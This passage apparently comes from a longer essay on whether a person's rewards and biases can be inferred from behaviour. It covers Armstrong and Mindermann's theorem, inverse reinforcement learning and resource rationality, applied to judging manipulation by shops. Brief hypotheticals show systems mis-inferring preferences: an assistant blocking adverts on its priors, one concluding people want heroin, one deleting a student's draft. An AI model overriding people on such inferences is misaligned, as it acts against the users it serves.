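They also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing one pair as the sensible one therefore adds information about the judge. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer people's wants from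 their behaviour, but nobody has found one that others accept.

These arguments make it very likely that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest description of the person's policy, which also has to record what she would pay for chocolate and for wine. Perhaps the shortest way to print a policy is to describe the person's wants and quirks and compute her behaviour from them, much as the shortest way to print a long table of planetary positions is to state the laws of motion and where the planets started. A degenerate pair would then contain the sensible one in compressed form. The failure to find a simple rule doesn't prove much, since physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either.

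Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that a sensible pair contains something that a policy does not: the person's regret in every situation, which shows where she goes wrong. For the degenerate pairs, regret is either zero or the same in every situation. Unless the person's regret can be worked out simply from the policy, the sensible pair must contain more information than the policy does. The referee had objected that the submitted paper did not justify its assumption about complexity, but found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The argument still has a gap, because if the shortest program for the policy already computes the person's actions from her wants and quirks, including her regret adds very little to its length.

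If Conjecture 9 is false, Occam's razor might lead an observer to the sensible pair. But the degenerate pairs and the mirror image would still be within c bits of it in complexity, so the observer would be relying on a difference that Armstrong and Mindermann consider too small to trust.

### Four verdicts on one advert

Suppose that under the sensible pair, buying the gadget is worth −1 to the shopper and not buying it is worth +1. Her planner picks the better option when there is no advert and always buys when there is one. The table shows her regret under this pair and its rivals, all of which predict the same purchases. The last column applies Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of overriding, which is based on high regret.

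| Explanation | Regret without the advert | Regret with the advert | What overrides her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | 0 | 2 | Showing the advert |
| Mirror image of the sensible pair | 2 | 0 | Withholding the advert |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever she does | 1 | 1 | Both |

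The paper gives the regret of the anti-greedy pair as −1 at each step, but by its own formula the regret is 1, since regret can't be negative. For the same pair, the wording of the definition also differs from the formula for the regret of a system's action. The formula compares the website's action with its alternatives, and since the shopper does equally badly either way, there is no override under the formula.

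The results of the outcome test and the process test also depend on which explanation we choose. The advert raises the shopper's regret under the sensible pair, lowers it under the mirror image, and leaves it unchanged under the other three. By the process test, the advert bypasses her reasoning under the sensible pair, because a rational planner with her wants would not have bought the gadget, but not under the greedy pair, because there she is perfectly rational throughout.

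More observations would not show which pair is correct, because both predict every purchase equally well. Suppose an AI assistant gives the sensible pair a probability of 90% and its mirror image 10%. It expects the shopper to get 0.8 without the advert and −0.8 with it, so it blocks the advert. An assistant that started with the probabilities reversed would make sure she saw it. Watching her buy more things would not change either assistant's probabilities.

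Armstrong illustrates the same problem with a machine whose complete program we know. The machine keeps pressing one of two buttons, and switches to the other whenever somebody outside presses a control button. The control might be overriding what the machine wants, like coercive brain surgery, freeing it from annoying social obligations, or changing which button gives it pleasure. The program is too simple to support one interpretation over the others. A person's brain has far more structure, which might support one.

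### What she would do if she wanted something else

A planner specifies what a person would do under every possible reward function, but the shopper has only one. One can reasonably suspect that the theorem exploits the other, hypothetical cases. The indifferent planner implies that the shopper would behave the same way if she detested the gadget, which is hard to believe.

We can't test the claim by changing her incentives. Offering her £50 to refuse the gadget changes her situation but not her reward function. Her policy already covers that situation, and the indifferent planner reproduces the policy exactly, so if she refuses, the planner predicts that too. Nothing she does with her present wants can show what she would do with different ones.

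Even if we ruled out planners that ignore the reward function, the greedy planner would remain, because it responds to every change in reward. So would the mirror image of any planner that responds to reward. We could even require the planner to be perfectly rational for every reward function except one, and let it produce the shopper's actual policy for that one. Such a planner is contrived, but it makes Theorem 1 true for any reward function we attribute to her. If her policy is already the best one for that reward function, an ordinary rational planner is enough.

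The planner affects the verdict on the advert only indirectly. We can calculate regret from a policy and a reward function alone, but restricting the planner narrows down which reward functions are possible. The objection is therefore a good reason to look for believable restrictions, though it does not show that we can infer them from behaviour.

### General relativity and the angels

Any set of data fits more than one theory, but scientists can still do their work. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that follows up the paper, compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations say. No experiment could distinguish the two. In practice this doesn't matter, because an engineer would build the same satellites under either theory.

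It does matter with preferences, because two accounts of the shopper may predict the same purchases, but an AI system that maximises one reward function will act very differently from one that maximises the other. According to a comment under the post, an AI system might learn that someone drinks coffee by mistake and would prefer to do without it. It might also conclude, by similar reasoning, that people really want heroin because they would be happy once they tried it, and that not trying it is their mistake.

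The post also claims that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational, but Proposition 7 states only that such an explanation is among the simplest.

Physics has a similar problem. A physicist could put everything into the laws, with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event in order, or put everything into the starting state and have laws that do nothing. If Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against Occam's razor works for planners and rewards, a similar one probably works here. The physicist can ignore these alternatives when only predictions matter, though the post concedes that the angels would matter to somebody who cared about them. Manipulation is different because a judgement about it concerns the part of the explanation that predictions leave open.

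*bias in rationality is much worse than noise* treats most radical scepticism, such as Descartes's worry that a demon is deceiving us, as irrelevant in practice. It treats scepticism about preferences differently, because an AI system has to get preferences right and simplicity doesn't help it do so.

### Why more environments do not help

Researchers knew long before 2018 that behaviour may not be enough to identify a person's reward function. They encountered this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from how someone acts over time. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides this older ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity is superficial, as when two reward functions differ only in scale. Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has seen the person in too few environments.

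A man who walks past a bakery on his way to the station may like the bakery or may only want the quickest route. If the council opens a shorter path that avoids the bakery, his next walk will show which, provided he is rational. An observer who can choose the environments a person acts in needs few of them. In the 2016 paper's algorithm, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states over which the reward is defined, so doubling the states adds a fixed number of environments.

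The ambiguity within a single environment has an exact form when the planner is fixed as a version of Boltzmann-rational choice that looks ahead. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the result, which says that behaviour identifies the reward function only up to changes of the form

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ is the factor by which the person discounts future reward. Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Over a whole sequence of actions, the added terms cancel except for Φ at the starting state, which no action can change. The person therefore behaves the same way under r and r′.

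The cancellation depends on where each action leads, so it can fail when the environment changes. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward, up to a constant. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues choose the most informative environments as they go, and learn equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations other tested methods need.

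All of this assumes that we know the planner. Villin and colleagues take the person to be optimal apart from random error of a known size. When she isn't, their guarantees include an additional error proportional to how far she falls short. If the man at the bakery might also be a creature of habit, we can no longer infer what he wants from his response to the new path, since he could keep to the old route out of habit while disliking the bakery. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows the person's full policy, which covers every such experiment, and a pair of planner and reward predicts the same behaviour as its mirror image in all of them.

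Economists make the same assumption when they estimate preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the economic and machine-learning methods and notes that both treat people as maximising expected reward. It describes a study which found that Denmark could make most of its citizens better off by lowering its tax on new cars and raising its tax on fuel. Such a welfare estimate uses people's car purchases as evidence of what they want. If advertising had exploited some of the buyers, the same purchases would support a different estimate.

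Even when we know a person's bias, their behaviour can reveal less about what they want than a rational person's would. Many people discount the future *hyperbolically*, meaning they are especially impatient about the near future. Someone might take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, yet prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such people's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for it.

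Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is harder because the observer has to learn both the planner and the reward function from the same behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024) describe it in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Supervised Reward Inference* that any method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn from cases where the reward is already known.

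### From what people do to what they ought to do

Armstrong and Mindermann read Theorem 1 as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume argued that we can't conclude what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. In their version, "what is" is the person's behaviour and "what ought to be" is her reward function. They also put the point in terms of probability:

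$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

To calculate how well a reward function R explains the policy π, we have to average over all the planners the person might have. That requires P(p), the probability we assign to each planner before seeing any behaviour. Without P(p), we can't calculate the average or use Bayes' rule to infer R from π.

The comparison with Hume is loose when applied to what the shopper wants, because that is a fact about her, and other evidence might reveal it even if her purchases can't. It fits better when we call something a bias, because then we are saying that she ought to have decided differently. Evidence about her mind might replace some normative assumptions about what she wants, but we would still need a standard for what counts as rational.

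The referees disagreed about how much the paper adds. One praised its originality and significance. Another complained that it made strong claims without experiments on people. The referee who had asked about the constant thought that the no-free-lunch part, including the half-maximal regret result, took little work to transfer from Everitt and colleagues. That referee advised putting more weight on the paper's argument about simplicity.

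People routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A commenter on Armstrong's post suspects that the agreement is narrower than it looks, because people mostly deal with others who resemble them.

Another commenter accepts that assumptions are necessary but thinks ordinary ones would be sufficient. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems enough to reject any reward function under which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replies that particular reward functions are easy to reject, but a great many wrong ones remain. He thinks adding enough examples to single out the right one amounts to writing it by hand.

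A third commenter proposes the condition that people should do much better than chance by their own reward function. For the shopper, the result depends on how often she sees the advert. If it appears on one visit in ten, she acts in her own interest nine times out of ten under the sensible pair, so the condition favours that pair over its mirror image. If it appears on nine visits in ten, the condition favours the mirror image, and she appears to want the gadget.

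## Assumptions about error that allow biases to be inferred

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a shopper's behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function, so separating her tastes from her mistakes requires an assumption about how she makes mistakes. Researchers have tried naming the bias in advance, learning it from examples, grading each answer for signs of bias, and deriving biases from the limits on human thought. Each approach makes inference possible by fixing in advance part of the line between reasoning and bias. To apply these assumptions to manipulation, we also need to know whether they still hold when someone is trying to influence the shopper.

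### Naming the bias in advance

The most direct approach is to specify a particular bias and infer how strongly a person has it, together with what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. Its model keeps the Boltzmann formula for random error but divides the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience. The model also includes her possibly false beliefs about things such as which restaurants are open.

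Evans and colleagues' main example is a walk to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. An identical branch was closer to where she started, so she would have gone there if she had simply wanted a doughnut. They explain her path as *naive* time inconsistency. She planned to eat at the café and didn't foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her once she was near them.

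Some invented numbers show how the inference works. The closer branch is four minutes from the start, the branch on Alice's route is five, and the café is seven. A doughnut is worth 10 to her, lunch at the café is worth 19, and k is 1 per minute.

| Where Alice is | Closer branch | Branch on her route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/5 = 2.00 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 19/8 = 2.38 |
| One minute from the branch on her route | Behind her | 10/2 = 5.00 | 19/4 = 4.75 |

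If there is no random error and k is 1, her path shows that the café is worth between 1.6 and 2 times as much to her as a doughnut. With a lower ratio she would have gone to the closer branch, and with a higher one she would have walked on. The path also rules out a k of 0.2 or less, since no values for the two meals would then explain it.

Evans and colleagues contrast Alice with Beth, a *sophisticated* planner who has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency implies that she prefers doughnuts, whereas their model gives a probability of only 0.59 that she prefers the café. This probability rises if the modeller assumes that large random errors are rarer.

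This model counts the undiscounted value of a meal as what Alice wants, and the extra weight she gives to whatever is close as bias. Suppose the doughnut chain chose its site because people pass it on the way to the café. Without that branch, Alice would have had a lunch worth 19 instead of 10, so the branch raises her regret by 9. A planner with no impatience would have walked past, so the chain fails the process test as well as the outcome test. But a modeller could move the discount into Alice's reward function, as with the mattress buyer's haste, and the chain would then have served her.

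Evans and colleagues support their reading with the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Her wish is good evidence that smoking is not what she values most, but that evidence doesn't come from her smoking.

In an experiment, 120 people saw Alice's and Beth's paths after seeing earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. The model's explanations are therefore much like people's. The experiment can't show that these explanations are right, because Alice and Beth are figures on a grid with no preferences of their own.

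False beliefs make the inference harder. If a noodle shop on Beth's longer route is closed, she may have been heading there because she thought it was open. An observer who assumes so will infer that she likes noodles, while one who thinks she knew it was closed will infer self-control or random error from the same path.

A known bias can sometimes reveal more about what a person values than rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which one she values more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. This helps only an observer who already knows the person is an optimist.

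Attributing the wrong bias to someone can be worse than attributing none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She has underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A system that attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. The researchers joke that the system might then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

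### Learning the bias from examples

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They used a *value iteration network*, a neural network built to imitate step-by-step planning. Given a map of the environment and a reward function, it produces a policy. After training the network, researchers can infer what a person wants by adjusting the reward function until the predicted policy matches what the person did.

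Their basic assumption was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the mirror image, in which she consistently works against the opposite goals, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- **She is close to optimal.** The researchers learn her planner and rewards together, while pulling the planner towards rational behaviour.
- **Her goals are known in some tasks.** The researchers train the planner on those tasks, then use it to infer her rewards in the others.

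Shah and colleagues tried this on simulated people who moved around a grid of rewards and penalties. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and others could plan only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm. That loss outweighed the gain, even when the researchers knew some of the goals. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

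That engineering problem now looks much less serious. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. One part of the network summarises a few recordings of someone's behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict how much reward that person gets in any state. Training reduces the gap between these predictions and the known rewards. The method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In a set of robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

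Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method makes the best possible guess, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. A manipulator has an incentive to break that condition. If a shop invents a new kind of countdown timer, the training data will not show how people with known goals respond to it. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan consistently, which has a similar weakness, and they acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

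The two further assumptions also place the dividing line differently. Under near-optimality, an occasional systematic mistake can count as bias, but a frequent one tends to be reinterpreted as a preference, so the assumption works worst for the people whom manipulators exploit most often. If timers make the hasty mattress buyer skip the comparison almost every time she shops, a model that assumes near-optimality is more likely to infer that she dislikes comparing.

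When some goals are known, the person who supplies them decides what counts as reasoning and what counts as bias. An engineer can tell people which object a robot should pick up. For mattress buyers, a researcher would have to decide what each of them wanted, and if he records every past purchase as the customer's goal, the network will learn to treat no purchase as hasty. Schwarzer and colleagues' method is also limited because it contains no planner. We could use its inferred rewards in an outcome test, but a process test would have no reasoning component to examine.

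### Grading each answer for bias

Instead of modelling the whole person, a system can grade her answers one at a time, as Horter and colleagues do when they lower β for RLHF labels that a language model judges to be biased. They convert the judge's estimated probability of bias, D, into β with a formula:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-m(\theta - D)\big)}$$

Here θ is a threshold and m sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment θ was 0.40 and m was 30, so β fell almost in a single step at a D of 0.40. A choice with a D of 0.3 got a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 got 0.05.

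The large gain over a fixed β described earlier came from training data with three biased labels for every correct one. The table adds two other ratios and gives the share of test questions the trained model answered correctly.

| Correct labels to biased labels | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A smaller experiment, with only 21 test questions, compared ways of estimating bias. When the judge scored the chosen answer, the trained model was right 54.6% of the time. When the judge scored only how likely the question was to provoke bias, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. This makes sense because some raters answer misleading questions correctly, and their answers are valuable. But scoring the chosen answer also makes a person's β depend on what they chose, however carefully they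 thought. If two shoppers see the same timer and the judge treats buying as the biased response, the one who buys gets a low β and the one who leaves gets a high β.

That is reasonable for questions with a correct answer. In the best-known example, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No similar rule settles the choice between surgery and drugs or shows whether the mattress buyer should have waited.

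The people who wrote the answer keys, rather than the language model, ultimately determined which answers counted as biased. For the smaller dataset, they included a psychologist and a medical data expert. On the larger dataset, a fairly small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored answers for bias. The researchers checked it against 20 annotated examples of each kind of bias and reversed its scores where it had the direction wrong. After this correction, it identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. The researchers also chose θ and m to separate biased answers from correct ones on a set of validation questions.

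### How wrong the assumed model can be

Any of these assumptions will be somewhat wrong about a real person. Skalse and Abate ask which errors still leave a usable reward function. Suppose g describes how people really turn rewards into behaviour, and f is the model that a learning system assumes. A person with the true reward function R* behaves according to g. With unlimited data, the system settles on a reward function R_H that would produce the same behaviour under its own model:

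$$f(R_H) = g(R^{*})$$

The model f is *robust* to the error if R_H is always equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires both reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard exactly when people take every action at least occasionally and take the best actions most often. For example, suppose three mattresses are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a group of buyers, who choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model infers values of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which are wrong but still rank the best mattress first.

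The same example fails the stricter standard. A policy of taking the best mattress with a probability of 55% and the worst otherwise has a true value of 1.10, which is better than always taking the middle one. Under the inferred values, the policy is worth only 0.99 and the middle mattress is worth 1.10, so the ranking is reversed. The Boltzmann model meets the stricter standard only if people are in fact Boltzmann-rational and the system's only mistake is assuming the wrong β.

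The model that assumes people always choose optimally isn't robust to any error, even by the weaker standard. It treats every action a person takes as one of the best, so any change in the set of observed actions changes the set it identifies as best. In this example, it implies that all three mattresses are equally good. The Boltzmann model also uses how often people choose each option, which is more information than it needs to identify the best one. The frequencies can therefore be wrong in many ways without changing the result.

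Both models remain vulnerable to two mistakes, a wrong discount factor and a wrong *transition model* (the account of what each action leads to). In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale where 1 is the distance between a reward function and its exact opposite. Even a tiny mistake in the discount factor or transition model can produce an error of about 0.5, roughly the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

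A tiny mistake about a person's discount factor can matter a great deal. As noted earlier, her behaviour stays the same if her reward function gains the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of her situation. Suppose a system assumes that her discount factor γ is 0.99 when it is really 0.98. The system can't determine whether her reward function includes 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because under its model the term doesn't affect her behaviour. With her real discount factor, the term has the same effect as a bonus of 0.01Φ(s′) for reaching s′. If Φ is 2,000 there, the bonus is 20 points, twice what the hasty mattress buyer lost by not comparing.

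This is a worst case. A system that preferred modest rewards would probably avoid such a large Φ, and Skalse and Abate note that some of the bad cases disappear if we restrict the possible reward functions. Their results rule out a guarantee but don't show that the typical error is large.

Still, manipulators can easily cause these mistakes. A false countdown timer makes the buyer believe she will lose the discount if she takes time to compare, so her transition model is wrong. A learning system that assumes she knows the discount will remain has to explain her hurry some other way, perhaps by inferring that she dislikes comparing. Impatience causes a similar problem, since the standard models all assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate. Evans and colleagues built two departures from rationality into their model by hand, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and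 these seem to have been a good choice.

### Resource rationality

A list of biases can be incomplete, and a learned planner reproduces people's mistakes without explaining why they make them. *Resource rationality* is an attempt to derive the mistakes from the limits of the human mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Lieder and Griffiths, recommend it for systems that learn what people want. On this view, much behaviour that seems irrational makes good use of limited time, attention and computation. For instance, a habit saves the effort of planning, and people may share a false story because they are sensibly rationing their attention.

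We can write the objective as

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim E}\big[\,U(h,e) - C(h,e)\,\big]$$

h is a way of deciding, such as "check three shops and take the cheapest", and H contains every one that the person's mind can carry out. E describes how often she meets each situation e. U is the utility of the result, and C is the penalty for the time and effort she spends. If C is zero and H contains every possible procedure, the model becomes ordinary rational choice.

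The line between reasoning and bias moves a long way, because mistakes that come from using limited resources well now count as reasoning. Only using a worse procedure than h* counts as bias.

Anchoring, in which an initial number pulls people's estimates towards it, is an example. Suppose a shopper is estimating what a mattress is worth to her, and thorough research would give £300. The page shows a crossed-out price of £500. She starts from that figure because such prices usually carry some information, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. She values the time and effort of each round at £15, and every pound of error costs her a pound.

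| Rounds of thought | Her estimate | Error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £500 | £200 | £0 | £200 |
| 1 | £400 | £100 | £15 | £115 |
| 2 | £350 | £50 | £30 | £80 |
| 3 | £325 | £25 | £45 | £70 |
| 4 | £312.50 | £12.50 | £60 | £72.50 |

Her best choice is to stop after three rounds, with an estimate of £325. If the crossed-out price had been £100, the same calculation would have given her an estimate of £275. The anchor therefore shifts her estimate by £50, even though no other number of rounds would have been better for her.

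The shopper can't do this calculation each time she sees a price, because it requires knowing the size of the error, which depends on the value she is trying to estimate. The most we can expect is a habit of thinking for about three rounds, suited to the crossed-out prices she normally sees.

### Does resource rationality identify preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that building these limits into a model of a person "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised, which is that simplicity alone cannot rule out the mirror image of a sensible explanation, where the person works to get what she likes least. Resource rationality can rule it out because such a person would be using her effort poorly.

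However, this works only if the modeller can't choose the costs freely. If we assign zero cost to the procedure the person uses and an enormous cost to every other, her behaviour is resource-rational for any reward function, including the mirror image, and the impossibility result applies again. Tying costs to something measurable, such as minutes or steps of calculation, prevents this.

The greedy explanation, in which a person wants to do whatever she does, is harder to exclude. She pursues that goal perfectly and hardly needs to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an unconstrained utility function rewards exactly the actions someone took. They suggest that utility functions are less plausible if they are too hard to compute. But a reward for following the gadget shopper's rule of buying only after an advert is very easy to compute. To exclude it, we have to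 assume that she cares about the gadget and not about whether an advert came first. That seems reasonable, but it is the kind of normative assumption that resource rationality was supposed to make less necessary.

Even with this addition, at least two resource-rational explanations fit the gadget shopper:

- **The advert saves her effort.** The gadget is worth 1 to her, but finding it unaided would cost 1.5 in time and effort. The advert cuts the cost to 0.2, so she buys.
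- **The advert catches her out.** The gadget is worth −1 to her. Of the adverts she usually sees, 80% are for things worth 1 and 20% are for things worth −1. Checking a product costs 0.3 and would save her 0.2 on average, so she buys without checking. Without an advert, she never thinks of the gadget.

The advert helps her in the first case and harms her in the second. She decides efficiently and makes the same purchases in both.

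An experiment could separate the two explanations. If an assistant checked the product for her at no cost, she would still buy it under the first explanation but refuse it under the second. This is an advantage over the unrestricted problem, where no further observation of her behaviour could help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose giving more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. They associate a person's preferences with how she would act if she were more thoughtful, reflective and informed, which is also a normative assumption.

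The modeller also has to specify the shopper's usual environment. In the second explanation, skipping the check is efficient as long as no more than 30% of the adverts she sees are for things she doesn't want. If the share were 50%, checking would save her 0.5 on average and cost 0.3, so buying without checking would be a bias. The dividing line therefore depends on the adverts she has seen in the past. Researchers could measure this, which is better than arguing about which heuristics are rational, but they would still have to decide how far back to look and which adverts to count. Resource rationality avoids non-identifiability only to the extent that someone can establish the costs and the environment independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

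### Exploiting an efficient habit

A habit that works well in ordinary life can fail when someone changes the conditions. Suppose a shop learns that shoppers start from a crossed-out price and adjust their estimate in three rounds, each of which halves the error. The shop raises the crossed-out price on its £300 mattress from £500 to £1,100. A shopper now starts £800 too high and ends at £400, so the shop can sell her the mattress for £390. Had she known how far off the crossed-out price was, she would have adjusted for five rounds and reached £325.

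The higher anchor fails the outcome test, because she would have refused to pay £390 if the crossed-out price had stayed at £500. It passes the process test, because three rounds of thought are her best procedure for the prices she usually sees, so her reasoning component responds exactly as she does. The shop has probably still manipulated her under the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, which covers exploiting heuristics as well as biases. It hasn't manipulated her under a definition that requires the influence to bypass her reason, unless the crossed-out price is false and that definition also covers misrepresentation.

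The shop could also leave the anchor at £500 and make thinking harder, for instance by hiding the specifications she needs to compare mattresses. If this raises the cost of each round from £15 to £60, her best choice is to stop after one round, with an estimate of £400, and she again overpays despite using her resources well.

One way to repair the process test would be to ask whether her habit would still be efficient if her usual environment included shops that inflate their anchors. The answer depends on how common these shops are. When only a few shops inflate their anchors, three rounds are still best on average, so these shops are exploiting good reasoning. Once most shops do it, she would do better with five rounds, and if she keeps to three, she has a bias. Whether a shop is exploiting a bias would therefore depend on how many other shops use the trick, even if it does the same thing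 to the same shopper.

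## Evidence beyond choices and the person's own judgement

A shopper who pays too much for a mattress may have been misled, or she may have reasoned as well as anyone could in the time she had. Her purchases alone don't show which. We could look at how she reached her decision, or ask her whether she thinks it was a mistake. Either kind of evidence can change how we judge the shop, but we first have to decide how to interpret it.

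### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies to an observer who knows only what a person does. In an appendix, they consider an observer who can also see how the person does it. Their example is a poker player called Alice, who has to decide whether to fold or call (match Bob's bet and compare cards). Alice holds a full house, kings and tens. Only four tens would beat it, and just one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold would give him that, but he has been playing very confidently.

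Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she expects to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under either one, given what she would believe about his cards in each case.

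Armstrong and Mindermann then write two short programs that Alice might be following:

| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and those on the table | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if that chance is | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Result in this hand | Call | Call |

Anyone who could read the program would apparently know what Alice wants, even though she does the same thing in both cases. This gets around the impossibility result.

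Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. With the names removed, the money program only calculates a number from its first two inputs and calls if the number is above 0.5. The number is high when Alice's cards are strong, so we take it to be her chance of winning. But in some forms of poker the weakest hand wins. If Alice thought she was playing one of those, the same number would be her estimate of the chance of losing, and the program would be that of someone in love. We can't tell from a program this short which game she has in mind.

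A brain contains far more than a few lines of code, and Armstrong suggests in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* that brain scans can help because they partly show how the brain handles particular concepts. In the comments on another post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he says he would look for a person's mental models of situations, with labels that mark some outcomes as better than others. A commenter points out that people also model the preferences of others they think about. Alice's brain presumably labels Bob's winning as good because Bob sees it that way, so an observer who found this label would need to know whether it reflected Alice's own preference or her model of Bob's.

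It seems much easier to watch Alice for longer and see how she responds when Bob flirts, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong replies that such observations convince us only because people share normative assumptions about how others work. He hopes to extract these assumptions and use them to interpret behaviour. The commenter objects that the rules people use to interpret one another are no easier to identify than their preferences. Armstrong agrees, but doesn't think either task is insoluble.

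### Choices that economists set aside

Economists face a similar problem when a person's choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use evidence about decision processes only to work out which choices to ignore.

They describe each decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options open to the person, given the information she has. The *ancillary condition* d is anything else that might affect her choice but shouldn't affect how we evaluate the result, such as a default option or an anchor. Suppose a web page says in plain text that a sale ends at three o'clock, and the mattress buyer compares other shops first. If the page shows the deadline as a ticking clock instead, she buys at once. X is the same in both cases, and only d differs.

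Bernheim and Rangel say a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. Neither comparing nor buying at once is unambiguously chosen over the other, so their criterion doesn't rank them. To reduce such ambiguity, they discard *suspect* decisions, in which the person has misperceived her options. In one example, a man chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that a brain scan found damage to his visual system, we should rely on his choice of x.

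One definition of a *mistake* is a choice made in a suspect situation that the person's choices in other situations contradict. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This counts as a mistake because they choose differently when they are paying attention.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore count failures of attention, memory, forecasting and learning as errors, and leave alone anything else that shapes a choice. A buyer who believes a false countdown timer has misperceived her options, so her purchase is suspect. With an accurate timer, we could discard her purchase if eye-tracking showed that the timer had kept her from noticing a delivery charge. But if she took in everything and bought because she hates to miss a bargain, we would have to keep it, and her two choices would remain in conflict.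 By this standard, the hasty planner, which gives triple weight to a loss threatened by a deadline, is mistaken only if the buyer has wrongly predicted how much the loss would bother her.

Bernheim and Rangel also say that anyone who tried to cover every conceivable decision would have to remove those that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". We can't use this rule to define manipulation, because applying it requires already knowing which situations are manipulative. The test of misperception avoids this circularity.

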